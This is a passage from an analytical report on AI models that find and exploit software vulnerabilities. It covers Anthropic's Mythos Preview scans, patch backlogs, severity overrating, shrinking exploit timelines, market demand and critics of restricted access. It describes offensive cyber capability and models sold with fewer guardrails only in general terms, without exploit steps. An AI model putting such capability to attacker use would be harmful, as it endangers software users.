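By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked only 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). If the unchecked findings are of similar quality, the 6,202 contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

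The maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the next bottleneck. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and they also have to deal with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others preferred to receive findings before they had been checked, and Anthropic sent out 1,129 of these.

| | Anthropic's open-source scan, flaws rated high or critical, May 2026 | Anthropic's open-source scan, all severities, September 2026 | OpenAI's Linux run, October 2026 |
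|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 | 26,153 | 2,308 |
| Confirmed or reproduced | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | no comparable figure | 1,724 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | about 2,500 | "hundreds" |
| Fixed | 75 | 202 or 421 | 61 of 948 |

By May, maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that 97 of 1,596 had been fixed, or 6%. Anthropic offered three explanations: the usual 90-day period before researchers publish a flaw had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work are overloaded.

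The September figures help to test the first explanation. They come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and could not reconcile that number with the 421 on its dashboard. Even if the higher number is right and every fix was for a flaw reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of the 1,596, well after 90 days had passed. Some of the rest may have been false alarms, since many reports went out unchecked, but the 90-day period can't account for most of the backlog.

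Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. They could assign paid staff to the work instead of having to persuade others to do it.

### How serious the flaws are

Claude tends to overrate severity. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity suspects that Claude applies a generic standard without knowing enough about each program. A maintainer may know, for instance, that no outsider can reach the faulty component.

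He also doubts Anthropic's latest accuracy figure, that 91.4% of checked findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. But those 247 entries make up 9% of the ledger, which is about what Anthropic's figure would predict. Most of the other entries have no outcome yet, and some of them may also turn out to be invalid or duplicates. Results also vary between projects. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

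Even a confirmed flaw may pose little danger to most users. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, assessed 481 Linux flaws published over about three weeks and found that none needed an emergency patch. A few were urgent, but only for people with particular equipment or settings. Linux developers give a public identifier to almost any bug that might affect security, so a long list of identifiers can look more alarming than it is. The flaws from OpenAI's October run, which came with working exploits, were a separate set.

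### Why a patch can help attackers

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. With open-source software, the corrected code is usually public before most users receive an update. Many businesses stay on an old version of the Linux kernel for years and rely on a supplier to copy important fixes into it. If the supplier doesn't recognise a fix as important, those businesses may remain exposed long after the flaw is public.

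Attackers used to need time and skill to work back from a patch to an exploit. Mythos Preview did something close to this on ExploitBench, starting from Google's fixes. Researchers usually withhold details for about 45 days after a patch appears so that people have time to install it. This delay offers less protection if a model can work out the details from the patch.

Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer who has worked on the kernel's security team since 2005, reports in *LLMs and the kernel security process* that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, began using a flaw before its fix was available. Such averages normally cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers use. Most of the fall came before 2026, so AI can't be the whole cause, but maintainers now have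 very little time to respond.

Keeping a flaw secret is also risky. Garrity found 18 cases in which someone had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. An attacker could also have found those flaws in the meantime.

### Do weaker models find the same flaws?

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) calls the project a public relations success and says journalists repeated its claims uncritically. Schneier finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing the details.

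A firm found "Copy Fail", a serious flaw affecting many versions of Linux, after its tool ran a language model on the kernel for about an hour, according to The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"*. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects. Riegler and colleagues got a tiny model to find every planted flaw in a program, but only with a lot of handcrafted help.

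Anthropic largely concedes this. It says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse at exploiting what they find. The Firefox experiment, with 181 exploits against 2, supports the claim about exploits. For finding flaws, the best evidence comes from OpenAI. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 Linux flaws. In October, the newer model reached 948 with the same supporting software. The October run cost about 2.4 times as much, which could explain part of the increase, but the newer model still found more than twice as many flaws per dollar, even though the kernel had received three more months of fixes.

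Older tools missed the FFmpeg flaw in five million automated tests, but one example can't show how often that happens. No source compares a model with the best conventional tools on the same code and budget. Schneier is probably right that many of the announced flaws did not need a model as strong as Mythos, though it is harder to argue that weaker models could have produced the exploits. If weaker models can find many of the same flaws, that is a reason to fix them sooner, because restricting Mythos will not keep attackers from finding them.

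### Whether defenders come out ahead

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their code before releasing it, which outsiders usually can't, and a single fix can protect every user who installs it. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Mozilla is also optimistic, and Firefox is the best example in support of that view, because a well-organised team fixed 271 flaws and can send updates directly to its users.

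Most software lacks those conditions. Developers now fix nearly 2,000 security flaws in each Linux release, up from about 500, according to TechSpot. Someone must review each fix, and the companies that depend on Linux must decide which ones to install. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a programme to help open-source maintainers and acknowledges that finding flaws does not protect users by itself. Under the programme, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them. Anthropic's partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches as well. In October 2026 Anthropic admitted that the risk had still not fallen enough.

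The overall effect probably depends on the age of the software and who maintains it. New code from a company that scans before release should contain fewer flaws than it used to. Old code in devices that rarely get updates may become more dangerous, because each published fix gives attackers information about a flaw while the device remains unpatched.

Patching faster also carries a risk, because a hurried change can break a working system. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack caused them (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But the director of national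 intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

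## Revenue, prices and spending: what the financial evidence shows about demand

Businesses are spending far more on AI for security than they did a year ago, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models for this. It is much harder to show that the models' cyber skill explains the developers' rapid growth. Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. By the time it announced Mythos Preview, its annualized sales had already more than tripled within about three months.

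### Why an organisation would pay

The shortage of security experts is one reason. Anthropic argues that the newest models have greatly reduced the cost and effort of the work those experts do. A company with one security specialist can have a model read all of its code, instead of asking the specialist to choose the most important parts to review.

Break-ins are also expensive. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, though it concedes that the total is hard to estimate. How much one company should spend depends on its own expected loss, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do. A review is worth buying if it reduces that loss by more than its price. If a breach would cost $5 million, for example, a review that cut the yearly chance from 10% to 9% would be worth $50,000. Companies can only guess at those percentages, so alarming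 news may raise their spending quickly.

Attackers may soon have the same tools. Anthropic predicted in April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks supports this. If a company waits a year to search its code for vulnerabilities, attackers may therefore search it first. Shao reports that businesses are under increasing pressure to strengthen their defences as models improve, and some may also worry that a competitor already has access to a better model.

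Regulators and insurers could eventually require companies to test their software with AI, though there is little evidence that they will. Anthropic said that its work with Glasswing partners might lead to recommendations on standards for regulated industries, but companies in those industries would not have to follow a developer's recommendations.

Most of these arguments for buying the product come from a company that sells it. They are plausible, but customers' spending is better evidence of demand than a seller's reasons to buy.

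### The security market and the products in it

According to Shao, the research firm Gartner forecast in September that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, up from $25.9 billion in 2025. This broad category could include email filters and network monitoring software as well as tools that search code for flaws, and much of the money may go to established security companies. If AI developers received a tenth of the 2026 total, they would share about $5 billion for the year, compared with the $17 billion that Anthropic alone took in from all its products between July and September.

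OpenAI has done the most to make security a separate line of business. It released cyber models in April, June and August, and a fourth, GPT-6 Cyber, in November. It sells access through Daybreak, a programme with two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red also supports simulating attacks and building tools for red teams. Shao reports that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks.

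Anthropic sells its general-purpose models with fewer cyber blocks through its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says all three tiers include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so customers apply for a level of access rather than a particular model. Google at first emphasised a small, cheap model that could repeatedly scan large amounts of code. Its Fairwind Program now also gives vetted defenders Google's most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. Google seems to expect demand for both cheap routine scanning and more expensive expert work.

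OpenAI also hired a chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity software industry. Shao reasonably presents the appointment as part of the company's push to sell security tools to businesses. But a chief revenue officer is responsible for all sales, and Rajic's experience selling security software to large companies could also help OpenAI sell them other software. The appointment and the four models are evidence of what OpenAI expects to sell, but Shao gives no sales figures for any of OpenAI's cyber products.

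### What a code review might cost

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Input is what the model reads, such as source code, and output is what it writes. The Glasswing partners did not have to pay these prices at first, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover substantial use during the trial period. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software security.

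Suppose a company has Mythos Preview review a large program, and the model reads 40 million tokens and writes 4 million. The program may be much smaller than that, since a model often reads the same code several times. The model reports 20 flaws that it considers serious. If its findings are as accurate as those in Anthropic's open-source scan, about 18 will be real and about 12 will be serious. Suppose too that an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs four hours to check each finding and eight to fix each serious flaw.

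| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 40 million at $25 per million | $1,000 |
| Output tokens | 4 million at $125 per million | $500 |
| Checking the findings | 20 findings × 4 hours × $100 | $8,000 |
| Fixing the serious flaws | 12 flaws × 8 hours × $100 | $9,600 |
| Total | | $19,100 |

The model accounts for about 8% of the total. If the engineers worked four times as fast, the model's share would still be only about a quarter. It could be much larger for a program in which flaws are hard to find and exploit. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. At that rate, 12 flaws would cost over $15,000, almost as much as the engineers' time in the example.

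One published price for human work is Google's $10,000 reward for exploiting a V8 flaw. It isn't directly comparable with the model's $1,500, because Google pays only for a working exploit, while the company in the example pays for the search whatever it turns up and gets a list of suspected flaws. A bounty is also a poor guide to the fee for a full penetration test.

The comparison is closer for a simulated attack, where the model has no clear price advantage. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at the engineer's rate above. If Mythos Preview used its full allowance of 100 million tokens, one attempt would cost at least $2,500 at list price, even if every token were input, and most of its attempts didn't complete the attack. A specialist may charge well over $100 an hour, and large customers may get discounts on tokens, so either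 could be cheaper. A company that can't find a specialist, or that needs a hundred systems tested within a month, may choose the model even if it costs more.

Some customers object to the price of AI. The Information headlined an article *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. On AI spending more generally, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of Mill, who calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" and says some open-source models are just as good. A cheaper model could replace an expensive one in security work only if it found the same flaws, and the evidence that it can is much better for simple flaws than for difficult ones.

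### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. Its figures are more reliable than those in a product announcement because companies can be sued for misleading investors in an S-1, but the results for the most recent months are unaudited.

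Anthropic divides its products into three groups, none specifically for security (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The Claude Platform lets businesses build their own software on Anthropic's models, Claude Code writes, tests and corrects programs, and Claude Cowork carries out office tasks. A company could search for vulnerabilities with the Platform or Claude Code, so Anthropic's revenue from this use could appear under either heading.

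The published breakdowns of Anthropic's revenue do not show how much comes from security. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) divides revenue by how customers pay, with usage-based sales making up 80% in the first half of 2026, and gives no figure for security. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives none either. The filing runs to about 300 pages, so both could have omitted a smaller disclosure, but neither describes security as a business that Anthropic reports separately.

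Anthropic's customer figures show how much it depends on large businesses. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, by 30 September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of those had each brought in at least $10 million. Banks, software makers and cloud companies of that size have a lot of code to protect, but they also employ a lot of programmers, so their spending does not show what they use Claude for.

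Anthropic warns investors that people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and says attackers have already used AI to find flaws, write malware and evade detection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also says its own models, which write a growing share of its code, could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. A catastrophic incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from later complaints that it hid a risk, so the warnings do not show how likely Anthropic thinks these events are.

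The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to a passage about data retention problems with Fable, the public Mythos-class model, and counts them among the reasons for a disappointing summer. If he is right, some customers hesitated to buy a Mythos-class model for a reason that had little to do with its abilities.

### Sales tripled before Mythos

AI companies often report a "run rate", which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to investment researcher Sacra's profile of the company, *Anthropic*. When Anthropic announced a later funding round, it said the figure was $14 billion and had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had reached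 $30 billion by 10 April.

Mythos Preview can explain very little of this rise. Anthropic had announced the model only three days before Fortune's report and limited access to about 50 organisations. Many partners had been using it for several weeks by then, but Anthropic's credits were meant to cover that use. Even if partners had used all $100 million in credits and then paid the same amount every year, they would have added only a third of 1% to a $30 billion run rate.

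The timing does not rule out a contribution from earlier models. Some customers may already have been using Claude Opus 4.6 for security work like its search of Firefox, but no published figure suggests that such work made up a large share of the model's use.

Coding is a better explanation. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, reports that Claude Code had at least $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the market for business coding. The analysts think customers will find it hard to leave because they have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. Rijo adds that most office workers who do not write code spend very little on Claude.

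But Claude Code's own sales don't account for the whole rise. Its $2.5 billion would be about a twelfth of the $30 billion run rate, although PitchBook's figure may date from earlier in the year, when both numbers were smaller. Other companies also build coding tools on the Claude Platform, and their payments would not count as Claude Code revenue. Without a full breakdown of sales by use, the evidence for coding's role in the rise is its market share and who spends the money.

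Some of the revenue may not reflect spending that customers intended. Axios reports an AI consultant's story that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and Willison notes that the client had set no limits on its employees' use. The story is anonymous and second-hand. If it is true, the client accidentally spent five times the total value of the credits that Anthropic set aside for Mythos Preview.

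### Growth slowed after Mythos

If demand for cyber skill were driving Anthropic's sales, growth should have sped up as more customers gained access to Mythos-class models. The revenue figures below come from Rijo, Nolan and Sacra.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Access to Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – | A few partners, in the last weeks |
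| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% | About 50 organisations, then about 200; the public from 9 June, with cyber blocks |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | The public, with cyber blocks; vetted users, with fewer |

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the first full quarter in which anyone could buy a Mythos-class model. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, but the amount of revenue Anthropic added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, 2.7 times the April figure after almost seven months. It had grown 3.3-fold in the three months or so before the Mythos announcement.

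This is not strong evidence that cyber skill failed to attract customers, because several other things changed over the summer. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz blames competition, saying that customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, since OpenAI released it on 3 September, with less than a month of the quarter left. It was also much better than its predecessor at both coding and cyber tasks, so even if customers left Anthropic for Astra, that would not show which skill mattered more to them.

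Anthropic may also have been unable to meet all customer demand. It has at times asked cloud providers for more computing than they would sell it, according to Franzen. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at well above its usual cost. Rijo reports this as a main reason for an operating loss of $567 million. When a company is short of computing, its revenue depends partly on how much it can rent, so Anthropic's revenue may understate demand for all its models, including Mythos.

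### Direct sales and the appeal of a stronger model

A developer can earn money from cyber capability directly, when customers pay for a model to search for flaws or test a network, or indirectly, if its success in security persuades customers to buy its models for other work. The available figures put a rough limit on direct sales but provide much less information about indirect ones.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offer in early June brought the total to about 200 groups. To supply a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, those groups would have had to spend an average of $8.5 million each on the model in three months. Only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spent $10 million on all its products in a year. Direct sales of Mythos to these partners were therefore probably well below a tenth of revenue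 in that quarter, although a few very large companies could raise the average, and Anthropic has since opened its verification programme to more security teams.

Even one per cent of an $80 billion run rate would be $800 million a year, enough for a substantial security company. Direct sales could also grow quickly if access widens, because many organisations that might want these models have not been able to buy them.

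It is less clear how long the demand will last. Customers pay mostly for what they use and often have no long-term commitment, so they could spend heavily to clear a backlog of old flaws and then cut back. Newer models kept finding serious flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had fixed hundreds, which gives some reason to expect repeat business. Companies also keep writing new code, which they can check before each release.

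Insurance Journal reports that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity together attracted new business customers. That is plausible, and the publicity around Mythos may have brought in companies that could not use it. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business customers in April, the month it announced Mythos, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Axios. But Anthropic's coding products were also attracting customers then, and a monthly count can't separate the two effects.

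Most of the growth also seems to have come from Anthropic's existing customers. The company reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, according to Rijo's account of the amended filing, which means that customers from a year ago now spend, as a group, nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the same year. If the two figures cover similar customers and periods, roughly three-quarters of the revenue came from organisations that were buying Claude by September 2025, long before Mythos. They may have increased their spending partly for security, but Mythos cannot have first attracted them.

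Even customers' own explanations for choosing a model might not show whether they are paying for cyber capability, because a company that chooses a model for coding also pays for some of the skill needed to find security flaws, even if it never asks for a security review.

Comparing spending on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could help separate the value of the two skills, because the models differ mainly in their cyber blocks. If Anthropic published what eligible customers spend on each, the difference would give some idea of how much they value the blocked skills. The comparison would have to leave out customers who cannot get Mythos 5, because they might have preferred it to Fable 5.

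## Restricted access as a commercial advantage: what customers, rivals and critics say

Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview after the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic was withholding the model because it was so good at breaking into software, which was also why security companies wanted it. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now access to models matters too.

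The lobbying shows that organisations wanted the model, but not how much they would have paid for it. Anthropic's credits made it free for partners at first, so some of the demand was for a free product.

### How access becomes an advantage

If two firms bid to test a bank's network and only one can use a model that builds working exploits, that firm can test more systems for the same fee. It can also prove that a flaw is serious when its rival can only suspect it. A software maker with access benefits by fixing flaws in its products before outsiders find them.

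Security companies also advertise their access. Escape, which sells AI penetration testing, announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted users. Escape uses its Anthropic access in Cascade, its testing product. In September CrowdStrike (2026), a much larger security company, announced that it would bring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to its Falcon platform.

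Escape's whole business is developing offensive tools, which Anthropic blocks by default, so Claude would be far less useful to it without verified access. But Escape doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, because Cascade gives each part of a job to whichever frontier or open-weight model does it best. Any advantage Escape has over its rivals also shrinks as model developers approve more of those rivals.

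*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of software flaws to measure the effect of access to Mythos Preview. It compares 13 companies and organisations that had early access with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models, over the six months before and after the launch. Disclosures by the group with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese group, an increase of about 36 flaws per company per month. The average number found by a company's own security team rose from about 4 a month to 32.

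The Chinese companies are smaller and follow stricter disclosure rules. Mosk's other comparison, with 26 large companies from other countries, is more relevant to commercial rivalry because nine of them are security vendors. The gap there was only about 40%. That figure covers just two months of access, and one of his two statistical tests falls short of the usual threshold for significance. But some of the 26 may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations to which Anthropic gave access, which would make the true gap larger.

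Access therefore seems to have helped companies find more flaws in their own products. Mosk has no data on whether it also helped them win customers.

### Who is left out

All of Anthropic's launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but rules that predate Mythos still exclude Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky.

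Mosk followed 7,237 independent bug bounty hunters, who also had no access to Mythos. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Outsiders' total reports to the partners roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024, so outsiders could evidently still find flaws without Mythos.

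Unpaid maintainers of open-source software got comparatively little direct support. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, while it offered its partners $100 million in credits. The Linux Foundation was a partner, but Anthropic searched many open-source projects itself, so many maintainers received lists of flaws without access to the model that could have helped fix them.

Smaller organisations may lack the staff to lobby a developer or build their own tools. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed congressional staff in April, one concern was the threat to critical infrastructure sectors with few resources. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Model Fight Spurs Industry to Hedge AI Defensive Bets* (2026) reports that by July, security leaders without access were trying AI agents, open-source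 models or more expensive frontier models instead.

The developer's interests could also affect whom it admits. Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners, are investors in Anthropic. But many other companies depend on their software and cloud services, so Anthropic also had a security reason to include them.

### What happened to security shares

In February investors feared that AI would replace security products. On 20 February Anthropic previewed Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. CrowdStrike lost more than 17% of its value in two trading days, according to SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026). B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) attributes the second day's falls to the same fear. Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, other cybersecurity stocks fall hard on new AI scare* notes that Palo Alto Networks had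 also reported poor results that week.

Security shares fell again in late March, when Fortune revealed that Mythos existed. Barchart's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet* links the fall to worries about demand for traditional security services, but adds that the whole market plunged that day because of geopolitical uncertainty. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto then rose when Anthropic named them as launch partners, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Within two days of the announcement, both were falling while the wider market rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributes their fall to Mythos.

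By June, investors had come to see the models as a source of demand for security products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026). CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described "a deluge of customer, prospect and partner inquiries" after Project Glasswing began. The company's shares had risen so much since its March results, by about 90%, that good forecasts still disappointed investors.

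Moadel (2026) gives other reasons for two later falls. *Cybersecurity Stocks Slide as AI Financing Jitters Spread* attributes an October fall to worries about how companies are paying for AI, and *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%* links a November fall to a change of mood after the American midterm elections.

| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
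| Week to 20 February | Anthropic previews Claude Code Security | −9.6% | more than −10% | Asianet Newsable |
| 23 February | Selling continues | nearly −10% | −3% | B2B News |
| 27 March | Fortune reveals Mythos | −7% | −6% | Webull |
| 7–8 April | Both companies become Glasswing partners | +6.2% | nearly +5% | Webull |
| 9 April | Renewed worry about Mythos | −7.5% | −3.9% | CRN |
| 4 June | CrowdStrike's forecasts disappoint | −7% | −3.3% | BNN Bloomberg |
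| 16 October | Worries about AI financing | – | −7% | Moadel |
| 5 November | Change of mood after the elections | −9% | – | Moadel |

The June, October and November figures are from the middle of the trading day.

A one-day share price move is weak evidence about its cause, because journalists usually look for a cause after a large move and can find several on most days. In April the same model supposedly pushed CrowdStrike's shares up by 6.2% and then down by 7.5%. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and CrowdStrike's 9% fall could be attributed to that launch, but Moadel explains the fall without mentioning any model.

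*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a better method to study 29 model releases. For each release, it estimates how a set of shares normally moves with the market, using data from a period that ends 30 trading days earlier, and subtracts that expected movement from the actual one. Suppose a share normally moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If it falls 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, the market accounts for half of the fall. Averaging over many releases also makes unrelated news on one day less likely to explain the result. But the study concerns companies' exposure to AI in general, not security companies.

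If investors had placed a high value on access to Mythos, the named partners might have fallen less than other security companies on 9 April. SentinelOne, which Anthropic had not named, fell 5.4%, less than CrowdStrike. Zscaler, also not named, fell 11.4%. These few companies show no clear pattern. By late October, CrowdStrike's shares were up 120% for the year, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Altman Says, "I No Longer Think..."*. That makes it hard to argue that the models ruined the security business, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from access to them.

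### "A bomb shelter for $100 million"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to sell Mythos. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restricted launch "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a bomb shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group.

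Other critics include Bruce Schneier, who called Project Glasswing a public relations success, and Alberto Romero, who is more concerned with politics. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, published in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero argues that the withheld model became the centrepiece of Anthropic's lobbying. In a May policy paper, the company called Mythos Preview a "wake-up call" and argued for tighter export controls and faster government adoption of American AI. Both policies could help Anthropic's business, whatever their other merits.

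These critics claim that Anthropic exaggerated the danger and that it profited from the warning, and each claim needs its own evidence. The first is hard to sustain in full. AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI also treated its own cyber models as dangerous. On 30 April, about a week after reports of his criticism, Altman confirmed that GPT-5.5 Cyber would go only "to critical cyber defenders", according to *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. Applicants had to describe their credentials and how they planned to use the model. OpenAI had been vetting security professionals since February.

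OpenAI, however, sold GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted only a version with fewer guardrails, while Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Altman could fairly say that his company had chosen the broader release. In June, Anthropic adopted an arrangement much like OpenAI's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The second claim is more plausible. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, thinks Glasswing is both a responsible safety initiative and good brand-building. He told Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Publicity on that scale was not inevitable, since in June OpenAI released, with far less fanfare, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*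 (2026). But even if Anthropic's warning is good for its business, that does not make the warning false.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

If the warnings were only marketing, the restriction should have cost Anthropic little compared with what it gained. The free credits were a modest expense. Anthropic valued them at list price, so if computing accounts for half of that price, providing all $100 million would have cost about $50 million, or less than half a percent of its revenue from April to June. (Altman's $100 million bomb shelter has the payment going the wrong way, since that was what Anthropic offered to give its customers.)

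Lost sales could have cost Anthropic more. Its annual revenue run rate in April was $30 billion, or $2.5 billion a month. If releasing the model to everyone had raised sales by 5%, which is a guess, a two-month delay would have cost $250 million in revenue. A public release would have raised sales only if Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve the new customers.

Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shares Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thinks the company probably lacked the computing to offer a model as large as Mythos widely. If so, Anthropic gave up very little by withholding it, and safety was a more flattering explanation than a shortage of chips. Anthropic has denied a shortage. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), responding to a report that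 the government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because computing was short. But that statement concerned a limited expansion, and Anthropic could have had enough computing for another hundred organisations without having enough for the public.

The restrictions could also drive customers away, because a security team can try a competitor if Fable 5 blocks its legitimate requests. The companies in Bloomberg Law's report were already experimenting with alternatives, though no one can say how much they would have spent on Mythos.

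A reputation for building dangerous models can also attract government intervention, so warnings meant only as publicity could backfire. In June a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic's warnings may have contributed, but Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the government's tougher line also followed a public clash over the military use of Claude.

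The measurable costs were small for a company of Anthropic's size, and the publicity was probably worth a lot. This makes a commercial motive believable, but it can't show that Anthropic would have released the model sooner without one.

### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

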